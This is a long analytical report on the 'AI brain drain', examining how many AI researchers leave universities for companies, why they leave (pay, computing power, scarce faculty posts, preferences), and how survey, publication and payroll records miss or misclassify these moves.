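*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, cites a figure from that work, whose model drew on nearly seven million papers. According to the model, researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as those with ten years' experience and an average number of citations.

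The comparison is between an extreme group and an ordinary one, and the two differ in more than age. Youth alone makes a much smaller difference in the payroll data, where researchers under 40 left six times as often as older ones in 2021. The factor of 100 also doesn't show how likely either group is to leave. The chances could be 5 percent and 0.05 percent, or 1 percent and 0.01 percent, and a university would worry much more about the first case.

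Stars may have a high chance of leaving and still be a minority of leavers, because highly cited researchers are rare by definition. With yearly chances of 5 and 0.05 percent, a group of 100 stars and a group of 10,000 average veterans would each lose five people a year. Losing the five stars might well do more damage, but both groups would add the same number to a count of departures.

### AI papers and the choice of company

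In the career profiles that Miserocchi and colleagues collected, AI papers are a better predictor of which company people join than of whether they join one at all. Each additional AI conference paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at one of the six top technology firms, but only a 0.2-point higher chance of a first job anywhere in industry. This implies that the chance of a first job at other companies fell by about 0.3 points.

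The link between AI papers and jobs at the top firms was stronger for PhD graduates. Each paper was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of joining one of these firms, an increase of 9 percent over the average chance. People with AI papers were also more likely to become research scientists and less likely to become engineers. Papers in other areas of computing predicted academic jobs, which is the traditional pattern.

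University researchers who publish on AI also move disproportionately to the top firms. An academic who published an AI paper in a given year was 1.1 percentage points more likely to be in industry the next year and 0.8 points more likely to be at a top firm, which more than doubles the average chance of such a move. The six top firms therefore received nearly three-quarters of the additional moves, compared with about 11 percent of all moves from academia in the same data.

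Miserocchi and colleagues found that more PhD graduates went to top firms and fewer took tenure-track posts, both among those from the 50 highest-ranked computer science departments and among the rest. They compared the two groups to check whether top firms mostly hired graduates who had little prospect of a faculty job. The change was slightly sharper for the highly ranked departments, and it also appeared when the researchers defined the best graduates by their AI papers.

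People who later joined a top firm had also been unusually productive. Before they moved, they published in AI, computer vision, language processing and web search at almost twice the rate of people about to enter tenure-track posts. Some of this difference may reflect their career goals, since a student who hopes to work at Google has a reason to choose a topic Google works on.

### Women, age and country of birth

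Akcigit and colleagues have the best data on the make-up of the two sectors in the United States. In the early 2000s, women made up a slightly larger share of AI researchers in industry than in academia, but by 2020 they made up a clearly smaller share in industry.

| AI researchers | Academia, early 2000s | Academia, about 2020 | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
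| Women (%) | 16 | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Women among the top tenth of earners (%) | 8 | 18 | 11 | 12 |
| Median age | 42 | 42 | 39 | 37 |

*Figures from Akcigit and colleagues. The top tenth of earners is the top tenth within each sector.*

Among scientists in all fields, women made up more than 40 percent of both sectors by 2020, so AI was well behind in each.

Women have a larger share of academia, but they also shifted towards companies. Combining the percentages with the study's headcounts gives about 600 women in academic AI research in the early 2000s and 3,500 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from about 670 to 5,200. The proportion of women AI researchers who worked in industry therefore rose from 52 to 60 percent, and for men it rose further, from 47 to 67 percent. These proportions are rough, because someone who worked in both sectors within the same five years counts in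 each.

Akcigit and colleagues don't publish exit rates by sex, but a rough calculation suggests that men's moves to industry explain only part of the rise in women's share at universities. If men had left for industry at 3.4 percent a year for 20 years, and women at half that rate, women's share of the original group would have risen from 16 to about 21 percent. The actual share reached 29 percent, and the overall exit rate was 3.4 percent only at the end of the period. Most of the rise probably came from more women starting academic careers and older, mostly male professors retiring.

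Some evidence suggests that sex also affects the direction of moves. Miserocchi and colleagues find that, among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference led men towards top firms and women towards tenure-track posts.

The median age of AI researchers in industry fell by two years, while the median in academia hardly changed. Among the top tenth of earners in industry, it fell by three years, from 44 to 41. Young academics moving to companies would help to produce this pattern, but so would companies hiring more people directly from doctoral programmes, or growing so fast that recent recruits outnumbered older staff.

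The published figures on country of birth cover only people in industry. People born in the United States made up 51 percent of AI researchers at American companies and other non-university employers in 2001–2010 and 45 percent in 2011–2021. The share born in China rose from 15 to 19 percent, and the share born in India rose from 8 to 10 percent. The white share fell from 63 to 56 percent, and the Asian share rose from 33 to 40 percent.

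Although these shares fell, the number of researchers in each group rose substantially because the industry workforce grew from about 7,500 to 18,000. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the workforce gained roughly 4,300 people born in the United States, the largest single source of growth, along with 2,300 born in China and 1,200 born in India.

Akcigit and colleagues write that industry increasingly attracts foreign-born researchers, but their figures don't show that foreign-born academics are more likely to leave. If more of the doctoral students in AI came from China and India, so would more of the industry workforce, even if every graduate were equally likely to join a company. Data on exit rates by country of birth, or on the birthplaces of AI researchers in universities, would show whether foreign-born researchers are more likely to move or just make up more of the field.

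### Which companies hire them?

The payroll study divides employers into incumbent firms, which are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees, and all others. Among academics under 40, the share leaving for an incumbent rose from 2.6 percent a year in 2017 to 3.8 percent in 2021, while the share leaving for other firms stayed at 2.6 percent. Incumbents' share of these moves therefore rose from half to about three-fifths.

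Academics aged 40 and over did not favor incumbents. In 2021, about 0.5 percent of them left for incumbents and 0.6 percent for other firms. Both rates were higher than in the early years of the data.

Akcigit and colleagues' "other firms" category includes a 50-year-old company with 200 employees as well as a new one with five, so it doesn't quite support their description of the flow as going to large incumbents rather than start-ups. It would also include Facebook, one of the largest recruiters of AI researchers, because the company dates from 2004 and was under 20 years old throughout the data.

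Companies can also change category as they age. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have become an incumbent around 2018, just after the rise began. In that case, a researcher who joined Google in 2016 counted as moving to another firm, and one who joined in 2019 counted as moving to an incumbent. This change would have lowered the rate for other firms unless younger or smaller companies were hiring more. That rate stayed flat, so moves to start-ups could have increased without showing in the figures. The overall rise in departures is unaffected, but old companies could account for less of it than the published rates suggest. Results for individual firms would show whether this happened, but Akcigit and colleagues don't publish them.

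In the payroll study, academics under 30 who left for industry went mostly to professional, scientific and technical services or to the information sector. Large technology firms operate in both sectors, since the first includes computer systems design. Leavers over 45 were much less likely to join the information sector and often went to health care and social assistance instead. The study's count of established researchers lost to industry therefore includes some who went to hospitals and similar employers, although people worried about an AI brain drain usually have other moves in mind.

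Professors who leave universities often start their own companies. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 departures and found that 62 of these professors (29 percent) founded start-ups, while the other 149 took jobs in industry. A list of hires by large companies would therefore miss a substantial minority of the professors who left.

The largest technology companies are more prominent in the publication data, where Jurowetzki and colleagues name Google, Microsoft and Facebook as leading destinations. But these data only cover people who continue to publish, and these companies employ many research scientists who write papers as part of their job. In the career profiles, which don't depend on later papers, most moves out of academia were to companies outside the top six.

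### Evidence from outside the United States

None of these sources gives a separate exit rate for the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada or China. The payroll records cover only American jobs. Jurowetzki and colleagues pool researchers from all countries, and Gofman and Jin combine Canadian universities with American ones.

Canada has the most comparable evidence, but it covers first jobs after the PhD. In 2025, nearly the same share of new computing PhDs went into industry there as in the United States, but CRA's figure covers so few Canadians that it could miss a difference of several percentage points.

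The career profiles collected by Miserocchi and colleagues could be used to compare countries. About 45 percent of the researchers report having lived or worked in the United States, while Germany, India, the United Kingdom, China and Canada each account for 3 to 6 percent. In a sample of about 150,000, that is 4,500 to 9,000 people per country, enough to estimate a yearly rate of moves. But Miserocchi and colleagues combine all countries in their results. The Chinese group also looks small for a country that produces so much computing research, perhaps because fewer researchers there keep a profile on the networking site. Those who do may be unusually interested in jobs abroad.

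Figures on country of birth don't show how many professors leave Chinese universities for Chinese companies. The growing number of Chinese-born researchers at American companies reflects migration and American hiring.

Pooling countries can also distort which traits seem to predict a move. For example, American universities might employ more highly cited researchers and also be closer to the companies that hire them. Citations would then predict moves in the combined data even if highly cited academics in each country were no more likely to leave than their colleagues. Comparing researchers only with others in the same country would remove this problem and show whether those who leave universities outside the United States also tend to be young and highly cited.

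## What explanations are given for the imbalance?

Professors, deans and economists mostly attribute the imbalance to pay, companies' computing power, a shortage of academic posts or what researchers want from a job. These explanations overlap. The companies that pay most also tend to have the most computing power, and a graduate who can't find a professorship may come to prefer industry. Returning to a university may also be harder than leaving one, which would keep the flows unequal even if equal numbers of people wanted to move each way.

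### Pay

Akcigit and colleagues measured the pay gap from employers' wage reports. Their figures are in 2015 dollars, which removes the effect of inflation.

| AI researchers | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent, industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Top 1 percent, academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Average man, industry | $120,000 | $158,000 |
| Average man, academia | $99,000 | $93,000 |
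| Average woman, industry | $88,000 | $113,000 |
| Average woman, academia | $79,000 | $77,000 |

*Yearly earnings in 2015 dollars, from Akcigit and colleagues. The top 1 percent rows compare 2001 with 2021. The other rows compare 2001–2010 with 2011–2021.*

The first two rows give roughly the pay at which the top 1 percent begins. In 2001 that level was twice as high in industry as in academia, and by 2021 it was five times as high. The gap grew by about 400 percent, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year, compared with 75 percent for scientists in all fields. The industry figures are probably too low because they include shares and options that employees have cashed in, but not options they still hold. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, says possible stock-market listings are one of the attractions of the leading AI companies, according to The News International.

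Few people earn these sums, since one percent of the 18,000 AI researchers who worked in industry between 2011 and 2021 is 180 people. On average, men in industry earned 21 percent more than men in academia in the first decade and 70 percent more in the second. For women, the difference rose from 11 to 47 percent.

Akcigit and colleagues calculate these averages by averaging the logarithms of pay and converting the result back to dollars, which gives very high earners less weight than an ordinary average would. For two people who earn $100,000 and $1 million, the ordinary average is $550,000, but this method gives about $316,000.

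The method gives low earners more weight, which matters for the academic average. Between 2001 and 2021 that average rose from $73,000 to $87,000, but after inflation it fell by 22 percent. A growing share of doctoral students could produce such a fall without any change in individual pay. Suppose a university employs 80 professors at $120,000 and 20 doctoral students at $30,000. Their average pay, calculated from logarithms, is about $91,000. If the mix changes to 62 professors and 38 students, the average drops to $71,000, which is also a fall of 22 percent.

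Adjuncts, who teach individual courses on short contracts, lower the average in the same way. Payroll records also understate some students' income, because certain stipends don't count as wages. Students probably don't explain the whole fall, since the share of academics under 40 hardly rose.

Professors earn much more than the payroll average. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, puts their salaries at $155,000 a year, or about $115,000 in 2015 dollars. The payroll average for 2021 is about $77,000 in 2015 dollars.

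Most of the widening came from rising company pay. The gap between men's average pay in companies and in universities grew by $44,000, from $21,000 to $65,000. It would still have grown by $38,000 if the academic average had stayed at $99,000.

Akcigit and colleagues also followed people who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018. Three years after the move, those who had left for industry earned 63 percent more, relative to their earlier pay, than comparable researchers who had moved to another university. For scientists in all fields, the premium was 23 percent. Some of these movers were new graduates, so part of the 63 percent is the difference between a company salary and a postdoc's.

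Department heads also point to pay. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern University told Sternlicht that corporate research jobs can pay five times a professor's salary. Birnbaum was trying to recruit a new PhD whom Google had invited to meet a co-founder and the chief executive. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, said that a star student with no work experience had left the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

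A large pay gap can explain why companies have the advantage in most years, but it does not fully explain the changes over time. The exit rate in the payroll data rose by more than half between 2001 and 2010, before top pay in industry rose sharply. Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell between 2022 and 2024, although there is no sign that universities had caught up on pay.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that companies pay far more but think universities shouldn't try to match their salaries. They argue on Schneier on Security that science needs people to do well at every level, and that pay inequality within academia has been growing for decades.

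### Computing power and data

Researchers who leave often say that they can't do their work at a university. When Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed data, computing power and a budget for safety research on the most advanced models, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. 张 writes that AI professors have been leaving universities for about 15 years solely because leading AI research needs expensive computing power that most universities can't provide.

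University researchers usually have a handful of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Eighty-five percent had no money to rent cloud computing power, and 66 percent rated their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a machine. Respondents heard about the survey through word of mouth and social media, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

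A whole campus may share a few hundred high-end GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report. Some academics have access, through joint projects and internships, to company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of such GPUs.

The gap also shows in who builds large models. 爱范儿 reports that academic laboratories built about 65 percent of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but less than 10 percent by the 2020s. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) notes that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The computing power used to train such models has doubled about every five months.

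Company researchers can also use AI models before the public can. Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that these models are months ahead of the public ones, and that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. If so, a professor with the same chips would still work more slowly.

Much AI research needs far less equipment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other systems are built. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, about what Khandelwal and colleagues found in universities. The average was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. Papers that used more computing power tended to be cited more, but some highly cited papers came from institutions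 with little of it.

Khandelwal and colleagues also found that academics can train larger models than they tend to assume. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion adjustable values, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With more efficient methods, four GPUs could train it in 18 days. But a model seven times the size would take the same four GPUs 170 days, which is longer than most doctoral students can wait for one experiment.

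The median of four GPUs may understate what researchers need, because a professor who needs 1,000 will probably never start the project, so it can't appear among the accepted papers. Needs are also rising. Among language-processing papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Papers with industry authors reported more computing capacity than others.

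Computing power can't be the main reason for most moves, though. In the career profiles, only about 11 percent of moves out of academia were to the six top technology firms. Some of the other employers also have large clusters, but many don't train large models. Access to computing power explains the move of a professor like Dragan much better than that of a graduate who becomes an engineer at a bank.

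If researchers leave universities to get more computing power, access to publicly funded computers should slow the departures. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme, gives academics access to computers and data. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, Allen and Taufer report. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. It is too early to know whether the programme will keep researchers at universities.

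### A shortage of academic posts

Some graduates may go to companies because universities have no job for them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that universities had created too few faculty posts as student demand grew. Creating more posts could close the gaps in teaching capacity, according to its paper *AI Faculty Shortages*, though budgets might prevent it. Inside Higher Ed, in an article reposted by CompTIA, reported that growing numbers of new computing PhDs had expressed interest in academic careers. Universities had restricted student admissions and class places instead of hiring enough teachers.

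New PhDs now outnumber academic openings. In 2025, departments in CRA's survey tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and knew what 1,589 new PhDs did after graduating, about four for every post. In 1979, there were more than two academic posts for every new PhD. The 1979 count covered a wider range of colleges, but that alone can't explain so large a difference.

New graduates also compete with more experienced people for faculty posts. In CRA's figures, only 17 percent of the assistant professors hired in 2025 came straight from a PhD. If that share held for all 303 posts that departments filled, about 50 went to new PhDs. Others found tenure-track posts elsewhere, since NCSES reports that about one in ten of the 2024 graduates already had such a post arranged.

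The growth figures give this explanation less support. The National Academies committee's numbers imply that, excluding postdocs, the number of graduates with definite jobs rose by about 77 percent between 2013 and 2023, and the number with academic jobs rose by about 63 percent. Academic jobs therefore grew almost as fast as the graduating classes. The committee's count includes jobs off the tenure track, so tenure-track openings may have fallen further behind.

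The 2025 survey contains evidence of both a lack of posts and a lack of willing candidates. The numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell that year, which suggests that universities had less room for new researchers. But when CRA asked why posts had stayed empty, 46 percent of the answers were that candidates had turned down offers, and only 7 percent were that the university was holding a post vacant for administrative reasons. Some of the candidates who turned down offers presumably chose other universities.

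Both can be true. A rejected offer leaves a post empty, so a department can shrink even if it has money to hire. Departments also tend to want the same few people. Suppose ten departments have one post each, 100 people apply to all of them, and every department makes its first offer to one of the same five applicants. Those five can accept only five posts, so at least half of the first offers fail, although 95 applicants received none. The departments that were turned down have to start again, perhaps after their second choices have taken other jobs.

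Johns Hopkins University had no trouble attracting applicants for professorships in its new data science and AI institute, where it plans to hire more than 100 tenure-track faculty. One of its professors told Sternlicht that it had received "hundreds" of applications.

CRA asked departments why existing posts stayed empty, so their answers don't cover posts that universities never created. The survey therefore probably understates the effect of tight budgets.

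Filling the 85 assistant professorships that were empty in 2025 wouldn't have changed the overall balance much. If new PhDs who joined companies had taken these posts instead, industry's share of the year's graduates would have fallen from about 62 to 56 percent. Universities would have to create several hundred more posts to hire as many new PhDs as companies do.

### What researchers say they want

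Researchers may prefer company jobs. The best evidence comes from a CSET survey, published in 2020, of 254 recent AI PhDs from leading American universities. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of four things extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research. Salary was not among the four, though graduates from abroad mentioned it more often than US citizens did.

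Most respondents were open to working in academia. Asked about future jobs, 75 percent would consider one in a university and 68 percent one in a large company. When they finished their degrees, 80 percent had planned on a career in American academia and 60 percent on one in the private sector, and many had both in mind. Yet industry took around two-thirds of new AI PhDs in the later 2010s. A shortage of academic posts and better offers from companies would each explain why so many people who were open to an academic career ended up elsewhere.

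Willingness to consider a job is weak evidence, however. Someone may be open to a professorship at Stanford but not at a small college in another state, and CSET's broad categories would not separate the two. People may also play down money when surveyed about their motives. The survey predates ChatGPT and the largest pay offers, so the answers could differ today. Khandelwal and colleagues' later survey found frustration with university equipment, but it covered computing budgets, not careers.

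Preferences may also help explain the link between AI papers and jobs at top firms. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that students who already want a company job may choose to publish at AI conferences. Companies may also use the papers to find able people.

Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, say they chose not to follow some of their colleagues to AI companies because they fear that if professors and students leave universities, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

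Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that he had received many offers of industry work but put his university commitments first. He thinks responsible AI depends on good teaching. He also values the freedom to try unpopular ideas, such as his model based on the intelligence of birds, while most company laboratories work on large language models. Luís Amaral of Northwestern objects to the companies on ethical grounds, because he believes they have exaggerated what their models can do and will harm society and the environment.

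These reasons come from a few people, and those who stayed in universities may value academic freedom more than those who left. Still, their reasons show that a large pay gap doesn't decide every case. Freedom and ownership of research may also attract some people to companies, if they would otherwise spend months applying for grants.

### Why going back may be harder than leaving

Researchers who want to return to a university need a publication record, but most publish far less at a company. In the payroll study, three years after moving, people who had gone to industry produced about 65 percent fewer papers a year than those who had moved between universities, relative to what each group had published before. They were granted many more patents, but hiring committees usually give more weight to papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, five years after the move, researchers at the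 top technology firms published about 57 percent less than those who had taken tenure-track posts. The gap was smaller for AI papers, at 46 percent, so AI specialists may keep a stronger record than other computing researchers.

Returning to a university usually also means a pay cut. A researcher who got a 63 percent raise by joining a company would lose 39 percent by going back to the old salary, and by then may have a mortgage and school fees that fit the higher one. Many technology companies pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, and employees who leave early give up some of those shares.

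Universities hire more slowly than companies. North American departments usually advertise faculty posts in the autumn and interview in the winter and spring for jobs that start the following autumn. A company researcher who decides in March to return to a university may therefore wait almost 18 months to begin. A professor moving to a company can often apply at any time and start within weeks of the end of term.

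Universities have few senior openings. In 2025 the departments in CRA's survey tried to fill 46 associate and 43 full professorships. A full professor who resigned and now wants an equivalent post would have perhaps 40 to choose from across all of computing, and only some would be in the right specialty.

A returning researcher may also have to rebuild a laboratory. The old students have graduated, the grants have ended or passed to colleagues, and the university may have given the space to someone else. New funding has become harder to win. NSF funded 19 percent of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26 percent the year before, according to Allen and Taufer. They stress that applications take much faculty time and that universities don't recover the cost of that time when a proposal fails.

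These obstacles may matter less than they seem. Departments hire from industry every year, and professors on leave avoid most of the obstacles because they keep their posts. The low return rate might also mean that people like their company jobs, which is why Joey Gonzalez expects his colleagues on leave to stay at AI companies. To tell barriers from preferences, someone would have to ask former academics whether they had tried to go back.

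### The fall in 2024 and the recovery in 2025

Explanations for the long-term imbalance may not explain its recent swings. Industry's share of all new computing PhDs fell by about eight percentage points between 2022 and 2024, then recovered most of the loss in 2025.

Weak hiring by companies is one possible cause of the fall. Large technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023, when many of the 2024 graduates were about to look for work. The dot-com crash had a similar effect on placements twenty years earlier. NCSES's figures fit this account, since fewer new computing PhDs had company jobs lined up in 2024 than in 2022. But the number of AI PhDs who joined companies rose slightly, so weak hiring doesn't explain the change for them. Academia's share also grew across science and engineering, including fields where technology companies hire few people.

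Part of the fall may have been a return to normal after the unusual peak of 2022, but changes in university hiring fit both the fall and the recovery. In the 89 departments and schools that CRA uses for its faculty trends, the number of assistant professors grew from 915 in 2020 to nearly 1,180 in 2024, then dropped to 1,100 in 2025. Few new PhDs go straight into these posts, however, so postdocs probably matter more. Universities pay many postdocs from research grants, and NSF made about 20 percent fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady. Allen and Taufer don't connect the drop in grants to graduates' jobs, but the timing is such that it could have reduced the number of postdoc positions open to the class of 2025.

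Sternlicht suggests that federal cuts may matter less for AI research than for other subjects because companies fund some of it. Johns Hopkins cut 2,000 jobs after losing $800 million in federal funding, but kept expanding in AI.

The larger graduating class would by itself account for most of the fall in universities' share of new PhDs in 2025. If universities had hired as many as in 2024, their share would still have fallen from 40 percent to between 34 and 35 percent, close to the actual 33 percent.

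This calculation doesn't show why the additional graduates joined companies. Universities may have had no room for them, or companies may have made better offers. The large rise in AI pay offers that Sternlicht describes came in the first half of 2025, when many of these graduates were choosing jobs. CRA's figures on unfilled posts could help distinguish between these explanations. The share of posts left empty by rejected offers should have risen from 2024 to 2025 if companies were outbidding universities, while universities should have advertised fewer posts if they were short of money.

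## How much do the records miss or misclassify?

American departments awarded 2,093 computing PhDs in 2025 but didn't know what 578 of the graduates did next. CRA's published figure, that 61.7 percent went to industry, covers only the other 1,515. Lists of papers, payroll records and online profiles have gaps too. These gaps mostly affect the measured size of the flow to industry, and several make it look too small.

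### Graduates with unknown jobs

Industry's true share would be lowest if none of the 578 had joined a company, and highest if all of them had:

lowest share = 935 ÷ 2,093 = 44.7 percent

highest share = (935 + 578) ÷ 2,093 = 72.3 percent

The same calculation puts academia's share between 23.3 and 50.9 percent. The two ranges overlap, so more graduates could in principle have gone to academia than to industry. But if all 578 went to one of the two sectors, at least 513 of them (89 percent) would have had to choose academia for that to be true. Only 34 percent of the graduates known to be in one of the two sectors chose academia.

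Departments probably lose track of graduates who join companies more often than those who stay in academia. A supervisor usually writes references for a student who applies for academic jobs, and may keep meeting them at conferences. If between half and three-quarters of the unknown graduates joined companies, industry's share was between 58 and 65 percent. The share could be lower if many of the unknown graduates had no job. Departments reported only 11 graduates as unemployed, but people may not tell their old department that they are out of work.

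The Canadian figures are much less certain because departments didn't know what 66 of their 140 graduates went on to do. Industry's share could therefore be anywhere from 33 to 80 percent.

Unknown outcomes can also create a false trend. Suppose 200 people graduate every year, of whom 130 join companies and 70 stay in academia. In the first year, departments know the outcomes of 63 of the academics and 78 of the company recruits, so industry's share of known outcomes is 55 percent. The next year they trace the same number of academics but 104 of the company recruits, and the share rises to 62 percent. This rise comes entirely from better tracing, and it is about as large as the one CRA reported between 2024 and 2025.

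There is no evidence that this happened, but CRA did change how it ran the survey in 2025. It moved to a new online platform, and each department's coordinator could send different sections to different staff. In the example, the proportion of unknown outcomes falls from 30 to 17 percent, so comparing the actual proportions for the same departments in 2024 and 2025 would show whether better tracking could explain the rise.

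### Departments that stop replying

The set of departments in the survey also changes from year to year. CRA invited 314 units in 2024, and 157 took part. In 2025 it invited 226, and 141 took part, so the response rate rose from 50 to 62 percent even though fewer units replied. The number of computer science units taking part fell from 150 in 2020 to 120 in 2025.

If two departments each award 50 PhDs a year, and one sends 40 graduates to companies while the other sends 20, industry's share is 60 percent. If the second department stops replying to the survey, the share rises to 80 percent. CRA warns that larger and more research-intensive departments may reply more consistently, so the missing departments could skew the figures in the same direction for years. The direction depends on where their graduates go, which the survey can't show once those departments stop replying.

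Before the 2025 report, CRA based its trends on whichever departments replied each year, so part of any swing in the older figures may come from changes in which departments replied. The trends now avoid this problem by using only departments that replied every year. CRA also leaves a department out of a chart if it skipped the relevant question in any year.

Using a fixed group doesn't correct for changes in how well departments trace their graduates, and it leaves out new programmes. Units with 25 or fewer faculty make up only 6 percent of the group, compared with 16 percent of all units that replied in 2025, so a shift towards industry at small departments could go largely unnoticed.

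### Researchers who stop publishing

Publication records miss the move when a researcher joins a company and stops writing papers. The two estimates of how much publishing falls after a move come from employment records that don't depend on later papers.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in papers per year | 64 percent | 57 percent |
| Time since the move | Three years | Five years |
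| New employer | Any outside higher education | One of six top technology firms |
| Comparison group | People who changed university | People who entered tenure-track posts |
| Papers counted | All papers in a large index | Papers at 89 computing conferences |

Akcigit and colleagues round the same estimate to 65 percent elsewhere in their paper. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 57 to 71 percent. It includes only people who stayed in industry for at least four years, so it leaves out anyone who returned to a university sooner.

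In the data that Miserocchi and colleagues use, the gap was about 52 percent after three years and kept growing, so the lower figure after five years doesn't mean that people start publishing again. The gap is probably smaller than in the payroll study because the top firms employ many research scientists whose jobs include writing papers. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that moves to these firms reduce the number of published papers by about 1,050 in AI and 1,978 in other areas of computing each year. They caution that this estimate is too high if people publish unusually heavily just before a move to attract an employer, and too low if their output would have kept growing at a university.

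One paper from a company is enough to reveal a move in publication records, so whether someone publishes at all matters more than how many papers they write. In the payroll study, people who left had a 65 percent chance of publishing in a given year before the move. Three years after the move, that chance had fallen by 30 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

Suppose 35 percent of leavers publish each year for five years. If every leaver has an independent 35 percent chance of publishing each year, about 12 percent will publish nothing over the five years. If the same 35 percent publish every year, 65 percent will publish nothing. The share of leavers who vanish from publication records probably lies between these extremes.

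Publication records understate the net flow from universities to companies because they miss researchers who stop publishing when they leave. For example, if 100 people leave universities for companies and 20 move the other way, the true net flow is 80 people. If 40 of those who leave never publish again, the records show only 60 departures. The records also miss some moves to universities, because an engineer who first publishes after joining one looks like someone who has always been an academic. If five of the 20 are missing for this reason, the measured net flow is 45 people, which is in the right direction but understated by almost half.

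Jurowetzki and colleagues also left out authors they could observe for less than five years and those who last appeared before 2015. Their main sample would therefore omit a student who published for three years and then joined a company as an engineer. A professor who published until 2016 and then left academia without writing another paper would be counted as having stayed.

The missing people may also distort the finding that highly cited researchers are more likely to leave. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms became less likely to publish work that anyone cited, but slightly more likely to publish AI papers in the most-cited tenth. If less successful researchers are the ones who stop publishing, the leavers who still appear in the records will be unusually prominent, and highly cited academics could seem more likely to leave than they are. Linking citations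 to payroll records would avoid much of this bias.

### Names and affiliations on papers

Publication databases have to match papers to individual people. Jurowetzki and colleagues found 1,165,913 apparent authors of AI papers and called the number "implausibly high", since only 294,000 had more than one paper. Some of the single-paper authors may be duplicates of people already in the data.

Researchers who change jobs are more likely to appear in publication data as two people. *The many faces of mobility* (2018), a study of scientists who move between countries, used a program that groups papers partly by the author's affiliation, so the study assumes that it undercounts moves. *Analysing Scientific Mobility and Collaboration in the Middle East and North Africa* (2020) cites a check against ORCID, a registry in which researchers list their own jobs. In that check, publication data identified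 about 63 percent of the people whose ORCID records showed an international move.

That check used a different database from the AI study and didn't cover moves to companies. Those moves are probably harder to detect than moves between countries, because a scientist who changes country usually keeps publishing.

The opposite mistake, merging two people who share a name, creates moves that never happened. If a database merges a professor with a company engineer, the combined person seems to change sector whenever one of them starts to publish more than the other. This adds false moves in both directions, so it affects the number of moves more than the net flow.

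Recording only one affiliation per year also hides part-time company work. *The demography of the peripatetic researcher* (2019), which used each author's main affiliation to study frequent movers, describes its count of moves as an underestimate.

Jurowetzki and colleagues may have put some institutions in the wrong sector. They used a word list to classify 10,381 institutions by name and counted about 19 percent as industry. A nonprofit laboratory with none of the listed words in its name would count as a company, which would overstate the flow to industry. For part of their analysis, they also used a registry that identifies companies directly, which reduces this risk.

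### Gaps in the payroll records

Payroll records can follow people who stop publishing, but only if a study can first match them to those records. Akcigit and colleagues matched 63 percent of author-paper pairs and found at least one author for 81 percent of papers. The share of people they found may differ from both figures, because an author needs only one match to enter the data. If each paper had an independent 63 percent chance of a match, someone with three papers would have a 95 percent chance of being found. People with many papers are easier to find, though by less than this calculation implies, because the 50-mile search limit can block every match for someone with a long commute. A student who published once and then joined a company is more likely to be missing, which would make the exit rate too low. Students whose stipends don't count as wages can also be missing, which partly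 offsets the effect of counting graduating students as leavers.

Wrong matches could raise the exit rate. About 16 percent of authors in the index have only an initial for their first or last name. A large university might employ both an AI researcher listed as J. Lee and a student of that name who works in the library. If the researcher is matched to the student, and the student later takes a job in a shop, the researcher appears to have left for industry. The share of successful matches hardly changed over the two decades, so matching problems are unlikely to explain why the exit rate rose.

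The lack of data on contractors can also put someone in the wrong sector. Suppose a professor earns $150,000 from a university and $400,000 from an AI company. The records count the professor as having moved to industry if the company pays wages, but as an academic with no second job if it pays consulting fees for the same work. Someone who resigns from the university to work only as a contractor drops out of the data and never counts as an exit, so the records understate departures as well as second jobs.

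Counting government, hospitals and nonprofit organisations as industry has the opposite effect. This makes little difference for new PhDs. If CRA had counted government jobs as industry in 2025, industry's share of known outcomes would have risen from 61.7 to 64.6 percent. The difference is probably larger for older researchers, who often left universities for health care. If a third of the leavers aged 40 and over in 2021 went to employers other than companies, the rate of leaving for companies was about 0.7 percent rather than 1.1 percent.

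The payroll study omits company researchers who have never published, so industry's share of all AI researchers in 2019 was probably higher than the study's figure of 68 percent.

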